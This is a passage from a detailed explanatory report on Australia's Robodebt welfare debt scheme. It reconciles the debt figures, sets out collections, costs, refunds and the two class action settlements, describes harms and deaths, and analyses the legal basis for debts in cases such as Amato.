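Clarke and colleagues spread the blame more widely, over poor data matching, faulty inference and weak legal foundations. But the matching was much older than the OCI, and it did less harm while officers had to investigate before raising a debt. Human review helped much less when officers had no duty to investigate. The officer who finally looked at Ms H's case, for example, repeated the computer's error.

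## How many debts were raised, and against how many people

Robodebt produced about 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Both figures come from the Royal Commission's report (pp. 402 and 410), as cited in Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). Some people had several debts because DHS could review more than one year of their records. Other published totals are much lower, mainly because they are counts of something else.

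### All debts or only averaged ones

The 794,000 includes debts that DHS calculated from payslips or bank statements. Most later totals exclude those because the government cancelled only debts that relied on averaging. In May 2020 it announced refunds for debts raised "in whole or part" by averaging, as AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* recounts, and it marked about 470,000 debts for refund. The entire debt qualified even if someone had proved their wages for 20 fortnights and DHS had averaged only the other six.

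On these figures, averaged debts made up about 59 per cent of the total, which is within the Royal Commission's range of 52 to 66 per cent for the years from 2017–18. The true share could be higher, because the 470,000 was an early figure for refunds and may omit averaged debts on which people had paid nothing.

A Senate committee estimated in its 2022 final report, *Accountability and justice*, that about 433,000 people had debts that involved averaging and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment. The Royal Commission gives 381,000 as the number of people who received refunds (p. xxix), so they must have paid something. That leaves about 52,000 people who had an averaged debt but had paid nothing towards it. Subtracting the 433,000 from the full 526,000 leaves about 93,000 people whose debts did not involve averaging.

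In October 2022 a new government dropped unfinished reviews of about 197,000 people. This figure does not count debts, and adding it to the 526,000 could count some people twice, since a person with a debt for one year could still have been under review for another.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 a year | Discrepancies found by data matching | Before 2015 | DHS |
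| About 20,000 a year | Discrepancies that staff investigated | Before 2015 | DHS |
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments in the first group of cases | Financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 | Royal Commission |
| 100,000 | Discrepancies reviewed by hand | July 2015 to mid-2016 | DHS |
| About 783,000 | Reviews planned | 2016–17 | DHS |
| 169,000 | Most likely initiation letters | Reported by January 2017 | Press reports |
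| More than 133,000 | OCI debts | July to December 2016 | DHS |
| 126,571 | People sent OCI debt notices | 2016 | DHS |
| About 794,000 | All debts, averaged or not | Whole program | Royal Commission |
| About 526,000 | People with those debts | Whole program | Royal Commission |
| About 470,000 | Debts marked for refund as wholly or partly averaged | Whole program, as counted in May 2020 | Government |
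| About 433,000 | People with averaged debts | Whole program | Senate committee |
| About 381,000 | People who had paid something towards averaged debts | Whole program | Senate committee and Royal Commission |
| About 197,000 | People whose unfinished reviews the government dropped | As of October 2022 | Government |

Politicians and journalists have often used these totals interchangeably. When the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, the government's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia), referred to "more than 500,000 victims". Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible for Services Australia, spoke of 433,000, according to The New Daily (2023). The larger figure is consistent with the number of people with any debt under the program, and the smaller with the number who had averaged debts. Money magazine's *What you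 need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the number of debts raised under the whole program at "400,000-plus", which is far too low. The magazine may have used the number of debts due for refund as the total.

Carney overstates the problem by calling all 794,000 debts legally unfounded and false. The government decided to cancel only the debts that used income averaging, and some of the others were based on a person's actual wages.

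### How quickly the number of reviews grew

Before the program, staff investigated about one in 15 discrepancies. The program's first group of cases covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, as reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. That is about 289,000 a year, close to the figure of 300,000 that DHS gave Glenn.

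DHS reviewed 100,000 discrepancies in the year of manual reviews, five times as many as before. For 2016–17, the first year of the OCI, it planned about 783,000 reviews, or 15,000 a week. This one-year target is easy to confuse with the 794,000 debts that the whole program eventually raised.

In 2017 the Parliament of Australia reported that the Department of Human Services had started between 10,000 and 20,000 reviews a week since November 2016, compared with 20,000 a year previously. This comparison leaves out the year of manual reviews, so the increase looks more sudden than it was.

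### Whether the figures count letters or debts

The 20,000 sent each week were initiation letters. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of the same Senate report, describes them as letters sent between November 2016 and March 2017. Some journalists mistook them for demands for money. In April 2017, for example, Bushell-Embling (2017) wrote in *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* of 20,000 "debt collection notices" a week, about 4,000 of them wrong.

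Even as a count of letters, 20,000 a week was probably a peak, not the average. At that rate DHS would have sent more than 400,000 letters over those five months, but according to the Senate report, the OCI affected at least 200,000 people in that time. A rate of 10,000 a week, the bottom of DHS's range, would give about 215,000 letters. If the 20,000 figure included reminders, that would also explain part of the gap.

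The 169,000 reported by January 2017 also appears to be a count of letters. According to SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected*, DHS raised more than 133,000 debts under the program in the second half of 2016. That is 79 per cent of 169,000, and DHS said at the time that about 80 per cent of its letters led to a debt. The 169,000 may cover only letters whose reviews had finished, because people who received one in late December still had time to reply. Either way, the figure is too high to be the number of debts.

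DHS told Glenn that it sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, all after the OCI began in July. This supports the same reading, because the number is slightly below the 133,000 debts, as one would expect if a few people had two. These people were about 8 per cent of the 1,569,911 to whom DHS sent debt notices of any kind that year, so most people who received a notice in 2016 did so for reasons unrelated to the OCI.

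The number of debts rose much more slowly than the number of letters. In the second half of 2016, DHS raised an average of about 5,000 OCI debts a week. Even from September, when it opened the system fully, the average was below 8,000.

Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery*, another chapter of the Senate report, records that DHS sent 6,600 letters to wrong addresses or online accounts. As a result, about 5,000 people first learned of a debt from a private collector.

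### Debts raised under each version

DHS sent 56,504 OCI debts to private collectors between July 2016 and February 2017, which it said was 42 per cent of the debts it had raised. That implies a total of about 134,500. The figure is barely higher than the 133,000 for July to December, so DHS seems to have raised few debts in the first two months of 2017, when it had paused parts of the system. Subtracting the debts of the manual year and the OCI from the program's total gives a rough figure for what came later:

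| Period | Debts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manual program, July 2015 to mid-2016 | No more than about 100,000 | Assumes at most one debt for each discrepancy reviewed |
| OCI, July 2016 to February 2017 | About 134,500 | Calculated from the debts sent to collectors |
| Later versions, from March 2017 | At least about 560,000 | The rest of the 794,000 |

The table sorts debts by when DHS raised them, so the last row includes some debts from reviews that began under the OCI. It also excludes the pilots, which covered only 2,600 people. Neither point changes the result much. About 70 per cent of all debts were raised after February 2017, while the OCI, the version that gave the program its popular name, accounted for about a sixth. The review counts in the Government Response show a similar pattern.

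If DHS raised 560,000 debts between March 2017 and November 2019, it averaged about 3,900 a week. That was fewer than the OCI's 5,000 a week, but it continued for nearly three years. The public criticism of early 2017 therefore came before DHS had raised most of the program's debts.

The share of debts sent to collectors can mislead if it is unclear which debts are being counted. DHS told the Senate committee in March 2017 that the share was about 10 per cent, and in May that it was about 20 per cent. The 10 per cent figure covered its whole debt program. For OCI debts, the figure was the 42 per cent that DHS gave later. Over the life of Robodebt, three private companies received nearly 300,000 debts, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023). That is about 38 per cent of the 794,000 debts.

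### Why 20 per cent was not the error rate

About 20 per cent of the people who received an OCI letter gave an explanation that DHS accepted, so DHS raised no debt against them. Journalists and some critics called this the program's error rate. DHS objected that a letter asking about a discrepancy was not a mistake just because the person could explain it. Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, gave the example of someone whose tax record showed a full year of work when they had worked for two months.

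The other 80 per cent of cases were not necessarily accurate, although DHS was right about what the figure measured. Someone who had lost their payslips or never saw the letter would receive a debt and be counted in the 80 per cent, even if they had been paid correctly. The Victorian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, made this point to the Senate committee, arguing that the true error rate could be higher than 20 per cent. The Australian Council of Social Service added that nobody knew how many people had agreed to repay money they did not owe.

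DHS also gave the committee an account that is hard to reconcile with debts being raised in 80 per cent of cases. According to Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, it said that most discrepancies were resolved once people clarified their details, with no further action needed.

Under the old manual process, 17.23 per cent of discrepancies in 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009–10 went no further after DHS contacted the person. The OCI produced a similar share, which Glenn found somewhat reassuring. But the OCI dealt with less risky cases, so it should have cleared a larger share. The similarity is therefore a warning sign, and it most likely arose because people who did not reply got a debt by default.

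### What other measures of accuracy show

The Royal Commission concluded that if the results of the 2015 pilot were repeated at full scale, 60 per cent of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. This figure was a projection from how many people failed to respond, not from checking debts against payslips.

North Coast Voices (2017), a blog that reproduced the department's answer to a Senate question, reports that DHS reassessments changed 19,980 debts between July 2016 and March 2017. DHS reduced 37.31 per cent of these (about 7,450) to zero and lowered the other 62.68 per cent (about 12,520), in some cases to less than $20.

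The 37 per cent is the share of debts cut to zero among the 19,980 that DHS had already changed, not among all debts raised. Of the roughly 134,500 OCI debts raised by February 2017, about 15 per cent were changed and about 5.5 per cent were cut to zero. Both of these shares could be slightly too high because, according to the department's answer, it recorded a debt again each time it reassessed it.

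The share of debts that were wrong was probably much higher than 15 per cent, though, because DHS usually corrected a debt only after the person asked, and many people did not know that they could. The Launceston Community Legal Centre told the Senate committee that people often had to use particular words to get a proper recalculation, such as asking for a "subject matter expert". Others gave up before DHS had finished correcting the debt. A South Australian woman's debt fell from about $14,000 to about $7,000 after a legal service intervened. She then agreed to pay the rest, although she did not believe she owed it, because the process had exhausted her.

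Few people took their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn DHS's decisions. DHS put the rate of requests to the tribunal at 0.1 per cent for the OCI, compared with 0.7 per cent for the manual process the year before, and argued that the OCI had not caused a rise in appeals. These figures are poor evidence of accuracy, since most disputes ended before a hearing and people had to go through the department's own reviews first.

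The closest thing to a direct test of accuracy is DHS's 2014 comparison of averaged debts with hand-calculated ones. Just over 95 per cent of the debts differed, but this figure does not measure the size of the errors. The Royal Commission's closing observations (pp. 655 and 659) give no percentage, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of them describes the program's results as "frequently inaccurate".

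Glenn had proposed that DHS test a large sample of OCI debts, including those of people who had never replied. If DHS had obtained payroll records for such a sample, it could have compared each debt with the correct amount and estimated how much it was overcharging people. It would also have learned how often the dates in the tax records were right. The ATO told the Senate committee that 49.1 per cent of the income records it sent DHS in 2016 covered a full year of employment. Some of the people in those records had probably worked for only part of the year.

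### What cancelling a debt shows

The government reduced averaged debts to zero because averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, and it did not first work out who had been overpaid. In the invented cases described earlier, the person who earned $500 every fortnight and reported none of it had been overpaid $5,200, but would have had that debt cancelled. The person who had correctly reported no earnings would also have had their $5,850 debt cancelled. The 433,000 are therefore people against whom the government used an unlawful method, some of whom had been overpaid.

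It is difficult to say how many discrepancies reflected real overpayments. Under the old manual process, roughly three-quarters or more of the cases that staff investigated went on to further action, which is some evidence that discrepancies often did. But those were the cases most likely to involve a debt, and the Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the overpayments to be found. If so, the hundreds of thousands of discrepancies that DHS turned to next contained fewer real debts, or smaller ones.

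The debts that the government left in place may also have been wrong. DHS could have counted a person's wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name, even if the person had supplied every payslip. The decision to cancel averaged debts would not have removed such a debt, because it did not depend on averaging.

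## What was collected, what it cost and what it did to recipients

By the time the government stopped using averaging, about 381,000 people had paid roughly $751 million towards debts that relied on it, or nearly $2,000 each. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation settlement. The government had demanded at least $1.763 billion, so people had paid a little over two-fifths of that.

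### How the government took the money

DHS deducted repayments from current recipients' benefits. The government also took tax refunds and money from bank accounts, which allowed it to collect from people who no longer received benefits.

The ATO took more than $200 million from Centrelink recipients' tax refunds in three years, according to InDaily's *Tax office rips $200m from returns over claimed Centrelink debts* (2019), though some of that was for debts outside Robodebt. The department responsible for a debt flagged the person to the ATO, which collected the debt without checking it. An official explained that "we don't go behind the debts". The ATO had also supplied the yearly totals that DHS averaged to raise Robodebt debts.

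Other people agreed to repay in instalments, some as low as $5 a fortnight, at which rate a $3,000 debt would take 23 years to repay. By March 2017 DHS had received only $24 million of the $300 million it had demanded under the OCI, and Kathryn Campbell told a Senate inquiry that repayment plans were the main reason for the shortfall, as SBS reported.

The ten per cent recovery fee increased many debts, and interest could increase them further after the government extended interest charges in 2018 from some student payments to other benefits (p. 264 of the Royal Commission's report, as summarised by the Attorney-General's Department). A 2016 law had removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts and allowed the department to stop some debtors from leaving the country. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, then Minister for Human Services, approved using these travel bans for Robodebt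 debts and commented, "We can go harder with this measure" (p. 266).

DHS also paid three private collection firms a commission on what they recovered. The firms received $11,609,795 between 2015 and 2021, according to AUSPUBLAW. The New Daily (2023) reports that DHS referred $955 million of debt to them and they recovered $97 million, so they earned about 12 cents per dollar recovered. Even if all $97 million came from averaged debts, it was only about an eighth of what people paid on those debts. DHS and the ATO must have collected most of the rest.

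The Royal Commission saw a conflict between the firms' interest in recovering as much as possible and their duty to treat people properly. When a firm recovered part of a debt, DHS gave it more time to pursue the rest (p. 506). DHS managed the firms' work closely and required them to warn people of the severe measures DHS could take if they did not pay (pp. 499 and 508).

### The savings promised in the budget

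The May 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching employment income, according to the Commission's overview (p. xxiii), which Beach quotes. The government then expanded the program, and a further measure in December 2016 contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget (p. 139). The savings budgeted for 2014–15 to 2021–22 reached $4.772 billion (p. 401).

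To save that much, DHS needed to raise a very large number of sizeable debts, collect them and do most of the work online. The Commission found that DHS had overestimated both the number of debts and their average amount (p. xxviii). DHS also completed only 214,842 reviews in 2016–17, little more than a quarter of the number planned, and the extra staff it needed added to the costs.

The budget process did not catch these errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme identified several flaws in the assumptions (pp. 432–434) and found that the government had included the measure in the budget for its projected savings while the proposal was still "embryonic" and inadequately tested. In its list of recommendations, the Commission called on Services Australia and DSS to record the data behind such estimates and give it to the Department of Finance for testing.

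### What DHS reported in 2019

*Centrelink's compliance program* (Parliament of Australia), a submission to a Senate inquiry, gives the department's own results to 30 June 2019. It reports savings as both "fiscal" figures, which in Australian budget accounts broadly count money when it falls due, and "underlying cash" figures, which count it when it changes hands.

| Financial year | Reviews completed | Fiscal savings | Underlying cash | DHS costs |
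|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 101,563 | $401.2m | $55.8m | $71.8m |
| 2016–17 | 214,842 | $324.5m | $148.8m | $110.4m |
| 2017–18 | 220,401 | $405.0m | $175.4m | $192.8m |
| 2018–19 | 418,835 | $804.6m | $333.5m | $231.0m |
| Total | 955,641 | $1,935.3m | $713.5m | $606.0m |

The program's net return was more than $1.3 billion on the fiscal measure but only $107.5 million in cash over four years. DHS spent more than it brought in during two of those years. The fiscal figure was useful only if the debts were valid and people eventually paid them.

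The Canberra Times reported slightly different figures from a departmental submission. DHS had recovered $785 million, people were repaying another $725 million under payment arrangements, and DHS was pursuing about $500 million more, mostly from people no longer on benefits. These amounts cover all the program's debts, including those calculated from payslips, so they can't be directly compared with the $751 million paid on averaged debts.

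DHS still expected another $2.1 billion in fiscal savings over the next three years. The government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone less than five months into that period.

### The net loss

The Royal Commission estimated that the program saved $406.2 million and cost $971.4 million, a net loss of about $565.2 million (Chapter 14, p. 401). The government accepted the figure. The savings were less than nine per cent of the $4.772 billion budgeted.

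The Commission's estimate of savings is lower than the cash DHS reported in 2019, probably because the government later returned what people had paid on averaged debts. Its cost estimate is higher partly because it includes suspending the program, winding it back and paying for legal advice. The $565 million loss predates the second class action settlement, which could cost the government up to $548.5 million more.

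### Refunds and the first settlement

The government expected the refunds it announced in May 2020 to cost $721 million. By August it had returned $545 million, covering about 80 per cent of cases, according to InDaily's *Australians repaid $545m from Centrelink's robodebt system* (2020). Campbell, who by then headed DSS, acknowledged that the program had caused hurt and harm.

The government also cancelled the unpaid part of these debts, about $1 billion by Beach's figures. Refunds and cancelled debts together come to roughly $1.75 billion. The refunds returned people's money but did not compensate them for going without it.

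Compensation came through a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, which began on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced the end of debts based on averaging alone. The applicants argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. The parties agreed to settle in 2020, and the court approved the settlement on 11 June 2021. The government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, and not to pursue certain invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

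The $112 million was separate from the refunds. It was interest on money the government had wrongly held, so individual payments were small. When Services Australia distributed the money to about 400,000 people in 2022, 54 per cent received less than $300 and a quarter received less than $50, according to Money magazine. At a hypothetical simple interest rate of 5 per cent a year, someone who had been without $2,000 for three years would be due $300.

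### Why there was a second settlement

The Royal Commission released thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen when they settled. The lawyers thought these documents could support a claim of misfeasance in public office. To succeed, the lawyers would have had to prove that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that the officials knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm.

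In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The parties reached an agreement at mediation in July 2025. That September the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the government would pay $475 million in compensation. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and set aside the orders approving the first settlement, but people kept what they had already received. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether officials had committed misfeasance, though Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017 onward.

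The government could pay up to $548.5 million under the new agreement. This consists of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for the applicants' legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the payments. Omni Bridgeway, the company that helped fund the appeal, receives $35 million of the compensation. After that and some smaller deductions, about $440 million remains for claimants, plus any interest it earns.

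Some reports give an even larger total, $2.4 billion. Information Age attributes it to the class action lawyers, as the amount "won or refunded" across both cases. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) calls it the cost to the government. The $1.763 billion in averaged debts, the $112 million and the $548.5 million add up to about that amount. But roughly $1 billion of it is debt that people never paid and did not lawfully owe, so calling the whole total a cost to the government is misleading.

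### Who can claim, and how much

The settlement sorts people by the kind of debt they had and whether they paid any of it:

| Category | Who is in it | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with a debt based wholly or partly on averaging who paid nothing | $1,000, with evidence of loss |
| 2 | People with a debt based wholly on averaging who paid some or all of it | $1,750 |
| 3(a) | People who paid more than they owed once DHS recalculated the debt without averaging | $1,750 |
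| 3(b) | People who paid no more than the recalculated debt | $1,000, with evidence of loss |
| 4 | People whose debts came from income information they supplied | None |
| 5 | People close to someone who died, if an averaged debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result | None; individual assessment only |

People in the first three categories can choose an individual assessment instead of the fixed payment. They can then claim up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to $20,000 for other non-financial harm. They can also claim further financial losses and aggravated damages, which have no cap. The administrator will reduce individual awards proportionally if the money runs short, but Beach expected it to cover nearly all of their assessed value.

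Some people objected to the exclusion of category 4. Beach considered it fair because the government had not raised unlawful averaged debts against people in that category. That limit is reasonable for a case about averaging, but it also excludes anyone whose debt was wrong for another reason.

People also had to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, and Beach later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 people had registered by the time the settlement was approved, compared with about 433,000 people with averaged debts. The first settlement had not required registration, and one objector argued that poor and marginalised people were unlikely to realise that this one did. Services Australia had sent the notices by post, email, text message or myGov, some of the same channels that had failed to reach people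 about their debts. Any compensation left over will return to the government.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, says people need not pay tax on the settlement money or report it as income, though keeping it in a bank account could affect their benefits. The agency expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 but does not confirm that anyone had been paid. Individual payments should start in mid-2028.

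### What recipients told the inquiries

Most of the evidence about harm comes from people's own accounts. Witnesses told the Royal Commission that the government had treated them as cheats and that they had lost faith in it. Some said that the stress of a debt demand had led them to consider suicide (p. 337). ACS reports that the Commission also found that people had taken out loans, drawn down retirement savings or used credit cards to repay debts. A later refund would not necessarily make up for the interest on a loan or the lost growth in a retirement account.

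The Commission described the effects as "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing" (p. 342). Bill Shorten cited this passage in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* had reached a similar conclusion in 2022 and added that the program had made people less willing to deal with government services.

This testimony is good evidence of how the program harmed people, but not of how many suffered each kind of harm. The individual assessments may eventually provide better information on psychiatric illness and financial loss, although they will cover only people who registered and chose that option.

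### What staff experienced

Agency staff also gave evidence, which the Commission discusses in Chapter 13, of heavier workloads, poor training and pressure to follow a process that might lead them to give people wrong advice. Some felt unprepared to help callers who talked about suicide. One worker reported having heard several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (p. 388).

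The staff union had been passing on members' concerns since early 2017, with little meaningful response (p. 393). The Commission did not assume that every employee had similar experiences (p. 386), but it concluded that the program had damaged the wellbeing and morale of some of the people who worked on it (p. 394).

### Deaths

The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide. AAP reported that one of them, Rhys Cauzzo, was 28 when he died in January 2017, while the government was pursuing him for Centrelink debts. DHS had learned in September 2015 that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The Commission found that his record should have carried a vulnerability indicator, and that DHS should have recognised this when it investigated after his death (p. 182).

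Jarrad Madgwick was 22 when he died in 2019. He was applying for Newstart when he learned of a debt of just under $2,000. His mother, Kathleen Madgwick, testified that he was very distressed and believed the debt would stop him from receiving any benefit, Riotact reports.

The Commission was also aware of a third death, which it said appeared to have resulted from a discrepancy letter sent in 2017 (p. 337). It was confident that there had been others, but gave no total. Services Australia could not provide one, and the Commission accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could collect reliable figures. Beach wrote in 2026 of "many documented cases" of deaths connected to Robodebt when allowing relatives to join the settlement, but no trial had examined each death.

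To estimate how many deaths the program caused, researchers would need to compare people who received letters with similar people who did not. A count of everyone who died after receiving a letter would include people who would have died anyway. If one person in every thousand died in an ordinary year, for example, about 526 of the 526,000 people with debts would die within a year even if the program had harmed nobody. The number could be higher because many recipients were already ill or in crisis when they claimed benefits.

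That kind of comparison could estimate a total but not explain why a particular person died. Explaining a death requires evidence about the individual, such as their health, what the agency told them and what they said to their family. Relatives who claim under category 5 will need this kind of evidence to prove the connection.

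## Who had the legal power to decide that a debt existed

For most benefits in the program, the secretary of DSS, the public servant who headed the department, had the power to decide that someone owed a debt. The secretary could delegate that power to officers, including DHS staff, and could approve a computer program to make decisions, but a decision alone could not create a debt.

### When the law creates a debt

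Under section 1222A of the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment is a debt to the government "if, and only if" legislation expressly makes it one. The main provision for overpayments is section 1223, which applies if the person who received the money "was not entitled for any reason" to it. Brumby-Rendell quotes both sections as they stood in 2018 and 2019.

Other parts of the Act, such as section 1067L for Austudy and section 1068 for Newstart, set the entitlement. These sections contain the fortnightly income test, so a decision-maker using section 1223 needs evidence of what the person earned in particular fortnights. Under section 1067L, wages generally count in the fortnight when a person first earns or receives them. The ATO total counted wages when the employer paid them, so pay for work in late June could fall into the next year's figure.

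The Act does allow the government to spread income over longer periods in a few cases. Section 1073 spreads certain lump sums over 52 weeks, but it excludes wages. Section 1073A lets the secretary spread some pensioners' earnings over up to a year, though the government told Parliament it did not intend this to apply to casual earnings. Section 1073B averages employment income, but only within a payment period of up to 14 days. Brumby-Rendell argued that Parliament would not have written these narrow rules if DHS already had a general power to average. The government did not rely on any of them to defend the program.

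### The secretary, officers and computer programs

Section 1223 does not name anyone who must decide that a debt exists. In *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan* (1982), a case about overpaid child endowment, the government argued that a similar section in an earlier Act worked automatically, so a tribunal had no decision to review. The Federal Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the facts determined whether the government could recover an overpayment, but an official had to decide that those facts existed before recovery could begin. In *Kalwy v Secretary, Department of Social Security* (1992), the court also required the secretary to show that Kalwy had received the payments before recovering them through a notice to a bank.

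A person could therefore owe money even if DHS's decision about the debt was invalid. The person in the earlier example with an unreported $500 every fortnight did owe $5,200, but DHS could not have known that from a yearly total. Without evidence that the wages were steady, its decision would have been invalid.

The secretary could not personally decide hundreds of thousands of cases, so officers used delegated powers. The secretary remained the formal party in tribunal cases, such as *Gosse and Secretary, Department of Social Services*.

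Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 also allows the secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. If the secretary has approved a program for this purpose, the law treats its decisions as the secretary's own.

If the secretary had properly approved the OCI, section 6A would overcome the objection that no authorised person had made the decision, but the evidence about wages would still be missing. An officer with a valid delegation could not lawfully guess what someone had earned, and a computer program acting for the secretary had no greater power. A compliance officer raised Amato's debt under Employment Income Confirmation, so a person had made the decision, but it was still invalid.

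### Who had to prove the debt

Terry Carney argued in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018) that DHS could not fill the gap in its evidence by asking people to disprove a debt. Carney is an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney and had reviewed Centrelink debts as a tribunal member.

He began with *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), in which the Federal Court held that neither side in a social security case has a formal burden of proof. The decision-maker must instead be satisfied of the relevant facts. Justice Woodward explained that a decision-maker who is still uncertain after considering all the evidence cannot be satisfied that a pension should be cancelled, so it continues. If the question is whether the person ever qualified for the pension, the same uncertainty means the decision-maker cannot be satisfied that they did.

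When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome therefore depends on what the law requires the decision-maker to find. To establish a debt, they must find that the person was not entitled to the money. Carney reasoned that if DHS could not tell whether the person was entitled to it, there was no debt. DHS had no formal burden of proof, but its claim failed if the evidence was inadequate, which lawyers call a "practical onus".

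Carney also concluded that averaging could not meet the standard of proof. The usual civil standard is that a fact is more likely than not. Under *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court decision, it takes stronger evidence to meet that standard when an allegation is serious or could have grave consequences. Justice Dixon warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Carney thought an alleged debt was serious enough for this rule to apply, because it could affect a person's credit standing and they might have to disclose it when seeking admission to a profession.

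The argument from *McDonald* is enough without *Briginshaw*. Lawyers might disagree about how serious a debt of a few hundred dollars is, but a yearly income total does not make it likely that someone earned one twenty-sixth of it in a particular fortnight. Whiteford's figures on recipients' uneven earnings further weaken the assumption that they earned the same amount each fortnight.

Carney also considered whether data-matching law gave DHS more power. The Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990 lets the government act on a match to recover an overpayment, after giving the person notice and 28 days to respond. In his view, the Act left the ordinary rules for proving a debt in place. The only new debt it created was for certain overpayments during the notice period.

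He accepted that DHS could use a discrepancy to start an inquiry and could ask the person for records first. He even thought it might be acceptable to calculate a minimum debt from bank deposits. But he objected to what DHS did when it still had no fortnightly figures. He later wrote in LSJ that nobody had offered a legal argument against his analysis.

### Masterton and Amato

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The government withdrew the debt, and the case ended without a ruling on averaging.

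Amato's case could have ended the same way. DHS had sent its letters to an address she had left about three years earlier, and one came back marked "return to sender". In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87 towards the debt, which she did not learn about until January 2019. After she sued, DHS used its legal powers to get her wage records, decided that she owed nothing and returned the refund.

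Her lawyers kept the case going by claiming interest on the refund for the year the government had held it. To decide whether she was due interest, the court first had to decide whether the government had been entitled to take the money.

The government argued that because Amato had not replied, officers could infer that she "did not dispute" the averaged figures or that she had reported her income wrongly. On that basis, they could form the opinion that she owed a debt. This account of the government's defence comes from Brumby-Rendell's submissions of 11 November 2019, which quote and answer it.

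This argument has some support in *McDonald*, where Justice Woodward accepted that a decision-maker may draw an unfavourable inference when someone fails to produce evidence that only they are likely to have. But Amato did not know that DHS had asked her for anything, and DHS could have obtained the records from her employer. Even if she had received the letters and ignored them, her silence would not have shown that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Brumby-Rendell argued that the government had reversed the burden of proof by assuming a debt existed unless the person proved otherwise.

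The government also relied on section 1229, which requires the secretary to send a notice to someone who has an unpaid debt. It argued that a notice could be valid even if an officer had miscalculated the amount. Brumby-Rendell replied that section 1229 only sets out how to notify people of a debt that already exists. Parliament had not given Centrelink's debt notices the same effect as a tax assessment, which is conclusive evidence of the amount owed unless the taxpayer challenges it through a special procedure.

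The government also struggled to justify the ten per cent fee. Section 1228B allowed a fee if someone failed to provide income information that social security law required, but DHS's ordinary letters did not legally require people to provide it. The government instead argued that Amato had knowingly or recklessly given false information, although its own review had found only a $1.48 overpayment and that she was underpaid overall. According to Brumby-Rendell, the government also accepted that there had been no debt to which it could add a fee, yet maintained that there had been a debt for which it could take her tax refund.

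The court did not have to decide between these arguments. The Canberra Times reports that the government conceded the main points in a letter on the Monday of the week before the scheduled hearing. Justice Davies made the agreed orders two days later, on 27 November 2019.

The orders declared that the government had not validly demanded the debt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's later summary, the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied them that Amato owed the alleged amount under sections 1222A and 1223. Carney's 2026 article cites the orders for the point that decisions without probative evidence (evidence that helps to prove a fact) were legally "irrational". Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) records that the government also conceded it had acted unlawfully in adding the fee and taking the tax refund.

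In slides from October 2020, Carney (2020) wrote that *Amato* had vindicated his analysis. The result matched his conclusion, but because the government conceded, the judge did not have to rule on Carney's reasoning about *McDonald* and *Briginshaw*.

### What the agreed orders left undecided

A consent order binds the parties but carries little weight as a precedent, because the judge does not resolve a contested legal argument. The orders in Amato's case concerned only her debt and did not settle whether the government could keep money from someone it really had overpaid, or whether it owed anyone damages.

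The government relied on the first of these gaps in the class action. In February 2020 it no longer disputed that averaging gave it no legal basis for asserting a debt, but it argued that some people had in fact been overpaid and that this gave it a "juristic reason", or legal justification, for keeping their money. The person in the invented example who owed $5,200 would have been in this position. The applicants replied that Australian law recognised no such defence. The parties settled before the court decided.

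In July 2020 the government extended its admission to debts based only partly on averaging. The orders approving the first settlement in June 2021 then included a declaration covering everyone in the class action. It made a debt decision invalid if all of these conditions applied:

- The person's benefit depended on their fortnightly income.
- The government assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
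- It based that assumption on ATO income averaged over a longer period.
- It had no other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

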